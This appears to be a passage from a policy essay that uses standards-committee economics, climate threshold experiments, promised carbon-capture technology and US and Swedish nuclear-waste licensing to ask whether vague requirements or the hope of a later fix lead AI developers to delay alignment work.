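The model leaves out any reward for being first. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), the first of two firms to invest can win a larger share of the market, while the second learns from the first one's experience. Depending on which advantage is greater, the firms either race to invest or each wait for the other to go first. Firms could race to build a safeguard that customers notice and value, but they are more likely to wait for each other to develop a method for controlling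 systems that don't exist yet, since it wins few customers today and competitors can read about the results.

### When a committee writes the requirement

Companies can also meet and agree on a requirement instead of watching one another. Engineers do this for compatibility standards, which let products from different companies work together. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees, whose members negotiate before anyone commits, with markets, where one firm commits and others may follow. In the paper's model, everyone wants a common standard but each firm prefers its own, so a committee can become a war of attrition, with each member waiting for the others to give in. The committee is slower than the market but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even counting the delay. It does better still if its members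 can also commit to a standard on their own.

One possible benefit of holding out is that firms with better proposals may do it longer. But Farrell and Simcoe (2009) show that picking a proposal at random on the first day is sometimes better than waiting for the best one to win. A neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even if it can't tell which proposal is best.

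Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured such delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Between 1993 and 2003, a proposed standard took an average of 774 days to go from first to final draft. Documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards took an average of 595 days. They go through the same process, often in the same committee, but companies have less reason to fight over them. By comparing the two, Simcoe could separate the effect of conflicting interests from ordinary slowness.

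He measured commercial interest by the share of a committee's email list that came from companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Company participation grew by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra delay. In his model, some delay is useful because the technology improves while the members bargain. Delay becomes excessive when members have a private stake in a particular design and cannot cheaply compensate the losers.

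The process has become slower since then. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) studied 8,711 of the organisation's documents in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*. One of the researchers reported in a message to an IETF mailing list, *Speed of the standards process* (2023), that the average time to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. The protocols also became more complex, so conflict may explain only part of the increase. In *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, Huitema found that the sampled documents took an average of three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group.

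A requirement for alignment could cause similar disputes if it favoured one developer's methods over another's. Even a slow committee can be worth waiting for. In the safeguard example, a requirement certain to arrive in three years and four months would be worth about 4.4 million euros to the developer today, more than twice what it would gain by building now. So just starting a committee could lead developers to postpone work, at least on anything it might rule out.

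### A catastrophe at an unknown threshold

In the cases so far, parties have waited because they expected to learn something. A series of experiments on climate cooperation shows that an unclear target can also reduce effort when there is nothing to learn by waiting.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost every member 15 euros. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

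Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that a computerised wheel would pick it after they had paid, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe. All 20 groups that did not know it suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen of these had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

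Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference. In half of the groups, the loss could be anywhere from 10 to 20 euros. Ten of these groups knew the threshold, and all ten succeeded.

A player's incentives explain the pattern. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth player's 15 chips decide whether the group reaches it. They cost that player 6 euros and prevent a loss of 15 euros. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, but an expensive chip costs 1 euro. The same chip is worth 2 euros to the group, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but no individual has a reason to pay for the expensive ones.

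The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying when 15/R + 0.05 is at least 1, so R can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 50 groups of ten.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
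|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Success ended between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, as predicted. (The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those from 2012, so the two studies probably share those groups.)

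The pledges are especially relevant to AI. In the 2012 results, players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did (166 chips on average, against 152) but bought only about half as many chips. In a questionnaire, the players who did not know the threshold described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute.

### How much of this applies to alignment?

Players who knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 still knew more than AI developers do, because they had the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tests a situation closer to an undefined requirement. In groups of six, each player had 40 euros and ten rounds in which to contribute. If the group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. One set of groups knew that the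 threshold was 120 euros. Another knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of 20 from 0 to 240. For a third set, a student in another room had decided how likely each value was, without knowing what the choice was for, and nobody told the players these probabilities.

All ten groups that knew the threshold reached 120 euros, compared with two of the ten that knew only the odds and none of the ten that knew neither. Average contributions were 121, 101 and 83 euros, respectively. The average of 101 was reasonable, since a group that knew only the odds did best on average by contributing 100. When players did not know the odds, their initial proposals were a poor predictor of what their group later gave. Their first-round contributions predicted it much better, probably because contributing cost them money.

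Better information can restore some of the effort. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a similar game with 240 people in Australia. Halfway through, the researchers gave some groups a narrower range for the threshold. Learning that it was between 108 and 132 dollars raised average contributions from 101 to 124. Learning that it was between 84 and 156 raised them only to 109, an increase that could have been due to chance. This suggests that vaguely clarifying what alignment requires might achieve little. But the paper also cites evidence that people contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

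The players in all these games were mostly students with small sums at stake, and none was racing the others to sell a product. In theory, if the catastrophe in the 2012 game had cost each player at least 95 euros instead of 15, buying expensive chips would have made sense even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Developers who believed misaligned AI would ruin them might therefore keep working on alignment without knowing how much is enough. But the experiments didn't test losses that large, and a developer that expects the harm to fall mainly on others is more like a player with 15 euros at risk.

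The players also couldn't choose the threshold. Nobody can choose how much safety work it takes to prevent a disaster, and that amount may stay uncertain for a long time. But a government can choose how much work the law requires and set a known penalty for doing less. Results from the groups that knew the threshold suggest that developers would then do the required work but no more, since seven of the ten groups that Dannenberg and colleagues told about the 120-euro threshold contributed exactly 120 euros. If the requirement were too low, developers could meet it and still not prevent the disaster.

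## Does hope of a later fix reduce effort now? Evidence from climate policy

In the war of attrition, firms that hope for a free fix do less work themselves. Climate policy offers the most direct tests of whether people really behave this way. Scientists and governments have been promising technologies against global warming for more than thirty years. Researchers have also run experiments to see whether such promises weaken mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They call this effect mitigation deterrence. (Many also call it moral hazard, an insurance term for the extra risks people take once someone else will cover the loss.)

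Individuals could slacken, they could expect others to slacken, or governments could slacken. The evidence is different for each.

### Thirty years of promised technologies

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson (2020) trace a series of promised technologies alongside changes in how governments expressed their climate targets. Their national examples come mainly from the UK.

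| Period | How governments framed the goal | Technologies promised |
|---|---|---|
| From 1992 (Rio summit) | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon |
| From 1997 (Kyoto) | Percentage cuts by a given year | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power stations |
| Around 2009 (Copenhagen) | A maximum concentration in the air | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn crops or wood |
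| 2011–2012 (Durban and Doha) | A total budget for emissions | Removing carbon dioxide from the air later |
| From 2015 (Paris) | A limit on warming | More removal, and possibly reflecting sunlight |

They argue that targets and technologies shaped each other, partly through computer models that search for the cheapest way to reach a target. These models discount later costs. At 5% a year, for example, 300 euros spent in fifty years counts as about 26 euros today. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in fifty years for 300 euros therefore looks cheaper than paying 100 euros to avoid emitting it now. So the models replaced early cuts with later removals, although hardly anyone had built the removal equipment.

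Modellers usually first included a technology as a way to save money. As emissions kept rising, they could find almost no way to reach the target on paper without it. The prospect of better options later made modest policies easier to justify, and made well-understood but costly and unpopular measures seem less urgent. McLaren and Markusson stress that the people making the promises may be sincere, and that the delay may become visible only in hindsight.

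The new targets also made failure harder to identify. If a country promises a 20% cut by 2005, anyone can check in 2006 whether it succeeded. A limit on global warming doesn't set requirements for individual countries. In some recent scenarios, temperatures pass the limit and come back down later, so even exceeding it does not count as failure.

This history fits mitigation deterrence, but it has no comparison case. Politicians who never wanted to act would also have welcomed a promising technology, and without one they might have found another excuse. McLaren and Markusson say that politics both prompted the promises and responded to them. We therefore can't use their account to estimate how much faster emissions would have fallen without the promises.

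### Carbon capture: the plants that were ready for it

Carbon capture and storage means separating carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and burying it. Promoters said it could cut a fossil-fuel power station's emissions by up to 90%. In the models, this allowed a slower and cheaper move away from coal.

From 2009, developers of large new power stations in England and Wales had to make them "capture-ready" by leaving space for carbon capture equipment and showing that they could foresee no barrier to fitting it later. The rule set no date by which capture had to start, so a station could qualify without capturing any carbon. According to McLaren and Markusson, the promise of readiness helped companies to keep building fossil-fuel plants.

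The British government also tried to get a full-scale project built. In 2007 it opened a competition for public funding, aiming to have a plant running by 2014. By 2011 only one bidder remained, at the Longannet coal station in Scotland. The government could not agree a deal within the 1 billion pounds it had set aside, and ended the competition that October. It opened another in 2012, again with 1 billion pounds, but withdrew the money in November 2015 while two bidders were still working on their designs. According to the National Audit Office, the two attempts cost the government nearly 170 million pounds. The government had promised a specific sum for a specific project, but it could withdraw the promise with few consequences for itself.

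Carbon capture also fell well short of plans worldwide. In 2009 the International Energy Agency called for 100 large projects by 2020. In 2020 the Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology, counted 26 in operation, able to capture about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Few of them were at power stations, and much of the captured gas went into oil fields to push out more oil. By early 2025 the International Energy Agency put capacity at just over 50 million tonnes a year, a little more than 0.1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

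Part of the promise may still be kept. In December 2024 the British government signed contracts for a gas-fired power station with carbon capture on Teesside. It is due to open in 2028, fourteen years after the original target.

The late arrival of carbon capture does not prove that anyone cut emissions less because they were hoping for it. Britain roughly halved its emissions between 1990 and 2023, largely by replacing coal with gas and wind, and it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Hope of carbon capture didn't prevent these cuts. It may have slowed them, but we can't observe how quickly Britain would have cut emissions if carbon capture had never been promised.

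### Do individuals slacken?

Experiments can provide the missing comparison, at least for individuals. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, surveyed 984 US adults and told some of them about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Learning about certain methods made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for policies to cut emissions.

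The same team later investigated whether findings in this field were mixed because researchers described the technologies differently. This time, discussing carbon removal did not limit support for climate policy, according to the University of Michigan Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*.

Most other experiments concern solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave Germans 10 euros each to keep or spend on carbon offsets at 1 euro apiece. Those who had read about the particles bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.0 among those who had read only about climate change. That difference could be due to chance,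 though it became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and attitudes, such as whether they felt a moral duty to cut emissions. But participants were asked about those attitudes after reading the text, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers also analysed only 658 of the 1,262 people who finished, excluding the others mostly for going through the experiment too fast. The study is better evidence against a large drop in effort than for an increase.

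In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) hid the purpose of their experiment from 2,284 Americans by mixing the climate text with texts on other topics. Participants could then give money they had earned to a climate charity. About 15% did so, whether they had read about solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or something unrelated. The results rule out a change of five percentage points or more, but five points is a third of all donors, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran a much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, and also found little or no effect, except with extreme messengers and wording.

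The effect of a promise may depend mostly on its wording. *Navigating Plan C*, from the information service SRM360, describes a study in which support for emission cuts fell when people read that solar geoengineering was a "great solution" that left little else to do, but not when they read a neutral description of it as a risky addition to emission cuts.

### When the fix is frightening

In surveys and donations, nobody has to guess what other people will do, which is an important part of a waiting game. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play in groups of three. In each round, players could spend up to 100 tokens on mitigation, which reduced everyone's losses from a coming disaster. In some sessions, they could also use a free technology later to reduce the remaining losses. Players spent 41 tokens on mitigation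 when the technology was available and 33 when it was not.

One likely reason is that the players feared the technology. Too much of it caused losses of its own, and the player who wanted the most set the level for the whole group. By spending on mitigation, players could reduce the need for the technology and protect themselves from the others.

In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (2023), Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy varied the risk of a later technological fix. They put 104 people into groups of four, and each group had to contribute 100 tokens to avoid all damage. If a group fell short, any member could deploy a free technology that would either prevent the damage or cost everyone all their remaining tokens. The players knew the odds before they contributed.

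| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Share of rounds in which the group reached 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 78 | 8% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% |
| 90% | 65 | 8% |

Players contributed more when the fix was dangerous and somewhat less when it was 90% likely to work. The drop was not statistically significant, but it is based on only 36 group results. In theory, players who cared only about their average winnings would have contributed nothing in the 90% case, so people cut their contributions far less than self-interest alone would imply.

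### Do people expect others to slacken?

*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) tested both what people do and what they expect of others. Their book *Climate Games* gives the details. Four "citizens" with 100 tokens each had to contribute 160 between them or lose everything. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could not contribute but could use a free technology that had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of averting the disaster. If it failed, the group was no worse off. The policymaker knew the exact chance, but the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used the technology.

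The citizens contributed about the same whether or not the policymaker used the technology. But the policymakers seem to have expected them to contribute less if it was used. When the technology had a 90% chance of success, 99% of policymakers used it, but at 10% only 39% did, even though using it could not hurt unless citizens contributed less in response. In a second experiment, some citizens didn't know the possible odds, which left more room for wishful thinking, but they didn't contribute less either.

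The researchers set the payoffs so that citizens always did best by contributing. The game can therefore reveal overconfidence, but it can't show whether people hold back when doing so benefits them, as it does for firms in a war of attrition that expect a free fix. The "policymakers" were also online participants, not officials.

Merk and colleagues cite surveys and focus groups in which ordinary people worried that solar geoengineering would become an excuse for carbon-intensive lifestyles. These people seem to expect others to become complacent, but experiments rarely find that this happens.

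Among AI developers, the same suspicion would encourage work in a volunteer's dilemma but discourage it where everyone has to contribute.

### Do governments slacken?

None of these experiments tested governments. Merk and colleagues say their results leave open whether policymakers or interest groups would reduce their efforts, and SRM360 makes a similar point about companies and governments.

If governments have slackened, the experiments suggest it probably isn't because voters heard about a new technology and stopped caring about emissions. The cause could still be the models governments consult, or companies lobbying for the option that looks cheaper. Markusson and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond doing both* that people now rarely call openly for carbon removal to make up for slow cuts. But many scenarios assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations'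 climate science body, still assume large-scale removal and so allow a slower move away from fossil fuels. A minister can rely on such a scenario without openly arguing that removal justifies slower cuts.

### Postponing with nobody else to wait for

A government or company may also delay without expecting anyone else to act. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin analysed people who give extra weight to burdens they face now. Such people can keep postponing a task they mean to do.

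Suppose a job costs $100 whenever someone does it, and each year of delay costs $20. Anna counts this year's costs in full but all later costs at 70%.

- If she does the job now, it costs her 100.
- If she does it next year, she pays 20 now and 100 later, which feels like 20 + 70 = 90.

So she puts it off, intending to do it next year. When next year comes, the job feels like 100 again and waiting feels like 90. After five years, the delays have added up to a burden of 100, and she still has the whole job ahead of her. With an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year, waiting would feel like about 115, and she would start at once.

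O'Donoghue and Rabin call someone like Anna naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will feel the same way next year. Someone "sophisticated" has the same bias but knows it. For that person, waiting two years would feel like 20 + 0.7 × 120 = 104, which is worse than doing the job now. A sophisticated person therefore acts at once if she can see that one year's delay would turn into two, and she never waits more than a year. Anna's sincere promise to herself makes waiting seem less burdensome than it is. A firm deadline would limit the damage, although Anna would still leave the job until the last year.

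Organisations differ from individuals, and a minister who leaves the costs to a successor is not procrastinating in this sense. But a company that plans to catch up on safety after the next release could be in Anna's position, even if it had no competitors.

*Climate Games* describes an experiment in which groups of six students took money from a common pool over ten rounds and could later pay to prevent a disaster. Taking more made the disaster more likely and more expensive to prevent. On average, each student took 31 of a possible 40 dollars. The groups then had to give back 53% of their money to be safe. They gave 52% on average, but only 7 of 12 groups paid enough. The researchers gave another 12 groups the same sums and the same disasters without letting them take the money themselves, and all of them paid enough. The students who failed could have afforded the fix, but having created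 the problem seems to have made them less willing or less able to agree on paying for it. The experiment shows that a group can put off a problem it has the means to solve and then fail to solve it, although this was not procrastination as O'Donoghue and Rabin define it.

### From emissions to alignment

The experiments give little support to the idea that merely mentioning a future fix leads individuals to make less effort now. The hints of reduced effort come mostly from cases where the fix seemed nearly certain or nearly complete. For governments, the history suggests that promises of a later fix caused the delay, but doesn't establish it.

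The promise that "the field will solve alignment" is closer to a nearly complete fix than to a risky one. People may have worked harder to avoid solar geoengineering because it frightened them, but few people would be frightened by a reliable method of alignment. The extra effort in the climate games may therefore have no counterpart in AI. (A plan to hand alignment research over to AI systems might frighten people more.)

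Climate policy also has proven alternatives. A government that gives up on carbon capture can build wind farms, but a developer that stops expecting a later solution to alignment has no proven substitute. It can put more into the same uncertain research or slow down. This could make hope more tempting than in climate policy, but it also means that developers may be waiting partly because they don't know what to do.

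Finally, like the threshold games, these experiments involved small sums and no companies competing for a market. Climate policy also has a measure that most people accept, so anyone could compare the 100 carbon capture projects planned for 2020 with the 26 in operation, and the tonnes captured with the tonnes emitted. Alignment has no comparable measure, so a shortfall of the same size could go unnoticed.

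## What happened when reactors were licensed before there was a plan for their waste?

Nuclear waste offers a rough comparison case, which climate policy lacks. In the 1970s the United States and Sweden were both building reactors without knowing where the used fuel would go. American regulators kept licensing reactors because they were confident somebody would find a place for the waste later. Sweden's parliament required reactor owners to show, before loading fuel into a new reactor, how and where they would dispose of the waste.

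After four to six years in a reactor, nuclear fuel no longer produces energy efficiently. It comes out hot, emits enough radiation to kill a person nearby within minutes, and stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Operators cool it in pools beside the reactor and can later move it into casks of concrete and steel. Experts want it stored permanently in a geologic repository, deep underground behind natural and engineered barriers. Neither country has opened one for this fuel.

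### Confidence in place of a plan

The utilities that built America's early reactors expected to ship the used fuel away once it had cooled, so they built small storage pools. They expected some of the fuel to go to reprocessing plants, which extract reusable uranium and plutonium. But President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977 because he feared plutonium would spread, and the pools began to fill. Without more storage, the Vermont Yankee plant would have had to shut down in August 1978, so its owner asked the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission for permission to pack 2,000 fuel assemblies into a pool meant for 600.

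The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the commission to stop licensing reactors until it had definitely found that the waste could be made safe. The commission refused in 1977, but said it would stop licensing reactors if it lacked "reasonable confidence" in eventual safe disposal. An agency appeal board then treated this remark as settled policy and used it to approve the denser storage at Vermont Yankee and at Prairie Island in Minnesota. One commissioner objected that the commission's confidence had never been tested in an evidentiary hearing.

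The opponents went to court. In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Leventhal (1979) agreed that the regulator could settle the question for all plants at once, although any answer "can never rise above a prediction". He told the regulator to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–09, when the two plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. The court left the permissions in force because cancelling them would have shut the plants. The environmental group still asked for a halt to licensing, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) replied that the ruling did not require one.

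The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not formally answer the court until August 1984. *NRC Waste Confidence Positions* found reasonable assurance that at least one repository would be available by 2007–09, the years the court had asked about. The commissioners relied partly on the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which made the federal government responsible for disposal and which they called evidence of "a strong national commitment". Yet Leventhal had noted five years earlier that Congress was relying on the regulator's assurances. The regulator was now more confident partly because of a law passed by Congress, which had let licensing continue because the regulator was confident.

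### From 2007 to "when necessary"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its "waste confidence" findings twice, in its *Waste Confidence Decision Review* (1990) and its *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010).

| Year of finding | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–09 | At least 30 years |
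| 1990 | Within the first quarter of the 21st century | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

Both dates have now passed. The commission dropped the date in 2010, saying it could not predict when a successful repository programme would begin. It still thought that building a repository would take 25 to 35 years once the government decided to build one. It was fair to admit the uncertainty, but dropping the date also removed the part of the finding that could be proved wrong.

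Only five years earlier, the commission had rejected a similar proposal from Nevada, which had asked it to presume that a disposal site would be available at some undefined time. The commission answered that such a presumption gave no basis for judging how likely disposal was or when it would happen. In 2010 it argued that the storage period still set a limit, though it had just doubled that period.

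"When necessary" meant before storage became unsafe. When asked why anyone should expect a repository by then, the commission pointed to lessons from earlier failures and from other countries. It also argued that it could not have expressed confidence in safe storage unless it expected a repository in time, which is circular. When a member of the public asked whether "reasonable assurance" meant 90%, 51% or 5%, the commission replied that it does not put a percentage on it.

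Several states and environmental groups asked for the finding to keep a date, because a date gave the government some incentive to act. Nevada and the nuclear industry's trade association both supported a finding without one, Nevada because it was fighting a plan to put the repository inside its borders, and the industry because it wanted licences.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission built the findings into its environmental reviews for new reactors and licence renewals, according to its *Waste Confidence* page. Opponents of a particular plant could not reopen the question. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck the findings down. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) wrote in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that reasonable assurance of success was "a far cry" from showing that failure was only a remote possibility, so the commission had to examine what would happen if no repository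 ever opened. He wrote that the commission had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". The commission had argued that overcoming political obstacles was not its responsibility.

For about two years afterwards, the NRC issued no final licences that depended on the findings. In 2014 it adopted a "continued storage" rule, backed by a study of the environmental effects of storing fuel, possibly indefinitely. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *State of New York v. NRC* (2016), while observing that the country still lacked a permanent solution. The pause in licensing had produced the analysis the court required within two years, but that analysis was of the effects of failing to build a repository, and nobody had to come any closer to building one.

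### A concrete promise that the government broke

The United States made some specific promises in the 1982 Act, which comes close to settling all four things that a promise can leave open. The Department of Energy was to start taking spent fuel from the utilities by 31 January 1998. In return, customers would pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a Nuclear Waste Fund. The Act set out a process for choosing two sites, and the department signed contracts with the utilities, which could sue if it broke them.

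In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in 2002 it approved the site over the state's formal objection. The department applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application and closed the office responsible. By 2025, according to its accounts, the department had spent about 7.5 billion dollars from the Nuclear Waste Fund on work towards a first repository, including Yucca Mountain.

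A House committee memo, published in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), says the administration abandoned Yucca Mountain for policy rather than technical reasons. After a court ordered the regulator to resume its review, the regulator found in 2015 that the repository could reasonably be expected to protect public health for a million years. Around 300 objections are still undecided, and Congress has not funded further proceedings. Yet Yucca Mountain remains the only candidate site the law authorises, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Energy has requested about 12 million dollars for work that includes guarding and maintaining the site and overseeing the fund (*Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*).

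Breaking the promise has been expensive. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported that the government's estimated total liability to the utilities grew from $6.9 billion in 2006 to $25.1 billion in 2013. According to the memo in Hill Heat, the government had paid $12.2 billion by September 2026, and the department estimated that the government could owe up to $44 billion more. More than 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel sat at 75 sites in 33 states, and the total was growing by about 2,000 tons a year.

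These sums did not force anyone to act, perhaps partly because of how the government pays them. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for claims against the government, so Congress doesn't have to vote on the payments and they don't come out of the department's waste budget. Taxpayers bear the cost, and few of them know about it. Utilities recover their extra storage costs through the courts, and their customers have not paid the waste fee since 2014, because a court ruled that the government could not collect it without a disposal plan. The fund that the fee paid into holds 51 billion dollars.

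The department responded to the threat of damages by changing its promise. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, describe the contract it has offered for new reactors since about 2009. The government need not finish removing a reactor's fuel until ten years after its licence expires. With a 40-year licence and the usual 20-year extension, that is 70 years after the reactor starts. If the department misses this deadline, it owes at most 5 million dollars a year, adjusted for inflation, and it may owe nothing if it missed the deadline because Congress failed to act. Bowen and Ponangi consider the change an understandable way to limit liability, but point out that it leaves the department almost no reason to act soon.

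In January 2026 the department invited states to host "innovation campuses" that might include disposal. Six have signed memoranda to keep talking.

### Sweden makes the owners show a plan

Sweden's 1976 election brought to power a coalition that disagreed about nuclear energy. The Centre Party opposed it, while the Liberals and Conservatives supported it. They agreed on the Stipulation Act of April 1977, which allowed the owner of a new reactor to load it with fuel only after showing "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" of the waste was possible. The translation is by KBS, the project that the industry set up in response to the Act. Owners could plan to store either the used fuel itself or the waste left after reprocessing, but the second option also required a reprocessing contract. According to KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), the Act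 applied to reactors whose owners had not sought final approval by October 1976, so it did not cover Sweden's older reactors.

A third reactor at the Ringhals power station was waiting for its operating licence, and its owner lost money every month it stood idle. Sweden's four nuclear utilities jointly founded KBS, recruited experts from universities and research institutes, and had a plan within about a year. *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (1981) calls the project a "crash study". The plan was to put the waste in engineered chambers about 500 metres down in granite, and many considered it the first complete scheme for final disposal anywhere. American regulators, by comparison, took almost five years to decide how confident they were.

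The Swedish utilities formed a joint fuel company in 1974, but IAEA's *Radioactive waste management* says that it focused mainly on reprocessing until the 1977 law made the need for work on waste apparent. *Model or Muddle?*, a study of Swedish waste policy, also concludes that the Act forced the industry to act quickly. Because the same companies changed within a few years, this is better evidence for the effect of the condition than any comparison with America, although they might have responded to the political hostility even without a law.

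No one can demonstrate that an underground waste store will be "absolutely safe" for 100,000 years. Since no evidence could literally meet that standard, officials had to decide what would pass, even though the phrase sounds stricter than "reasonable assurance", and they had to do so while finished reactors stood idle. The anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen argued that proof would have required digging shafts 500 metres deep and tunnelling through the rock at that level to see whether enough of it was sound. That would have taken several years. Folkkampanjen believed the industry and the authorities had quietly agreed to get around the Act. The campaign wanted to stop the reactors, but it was right that producing a plan is much easier than proving a site.

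The wider dispute went to a referendum in 1980, after which the utilities fuelled their waiting reactors. The Act had little influence on the owners of those reactors after that, because the reactors were already fuelled. In 1984 Sweden replaced the Act with a law that, among other things, required reactor owners to submit a research programme to the authorities every three years.

The utilities' waste company, SKB, eventually developed the paper plan into a design called KBS-3, which encloses the fuel in copper capsules and buries them in clay in the bedrock. In January 2022, almost 45 years after the Stipulation Act, the government gave SKB permission to build the repository and a plant to encapsulate the fuel, as the law firm Lindahl describes in *Final disposal for used nuclear fuel*. Greenpeace complained that the government had ignored scientists who expected the copper to corrode much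 faster than planned, SpaceWar reported at the time. SKB began work at the site, near the Forsmark power station, in January 2025 and does not expect to bury any fuel before the 2030s. Finland, which uses a version of the same design, licensed the world's first permanent repository in October 2026, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026).

### How much was due to the condition?

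The condition's clearest effect was to change who had a reason to plan, and when. In the war of attrition, players act sooner when waiting hurts them more. Before 1977 a Swedish utility lost little by leaving the waste for later, but afterwards it could lose the use of a finished reactor. In the United States, utilities had nothing to gain by designing a repository, since the regulator would license their reactors anyway and the government had taken over the job. The Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure*, from a think tank that favours smaller government, attributes the companies' lack of interest to the government's taking responsibility for the waste. This is an alternative to the explanation based on vague promises, and the two are hard to separate because Sweden both imposed a condition and left the work with the companies.

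In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a demonstrated method of permanent waste disposal. This condition was at least as strict as Sweden's, but California's utilities had no power to satisfy it. They built no new reactors under it, and it produced no repository. This is a little evidence that a condition prompts work only if the party it hurts is also able to do the work.

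The condition cannot explain why Sweden found a site and the United States did not. Local consent probably mattered more. Oskarshamn, the municipality that hosts Sweden's interim fuel store, welcomed the 2022 decision, whereas Congress overrode Nevada's objection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credited Finland and Sweden with deliberate efforts to win public support. Sweden also has far less spent fuel to bury, with about 7,500 tonnes in interim storage in 2022.

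Geology is a weaker explanation. By 1990 the American regulator's staff had found no disqualifying flaw in any of the nine sites the Department of Energy had listed as potentially acceptable. The country had plausible sites and plenty of money, but no state was willing to take the waste.

It is also unclear whether the waste confidence findings slowed the American programme. The department spent billions on Yucca Mountain while they were in force, and Nevada would have fought the project whatever the regulator predicted. But the findings certainly allowed reactors to keep producing waste in the meantime. If licences had depended on a repository, utilities might have pressed Congress harder and sooner, or the country might have had fewer reactors.

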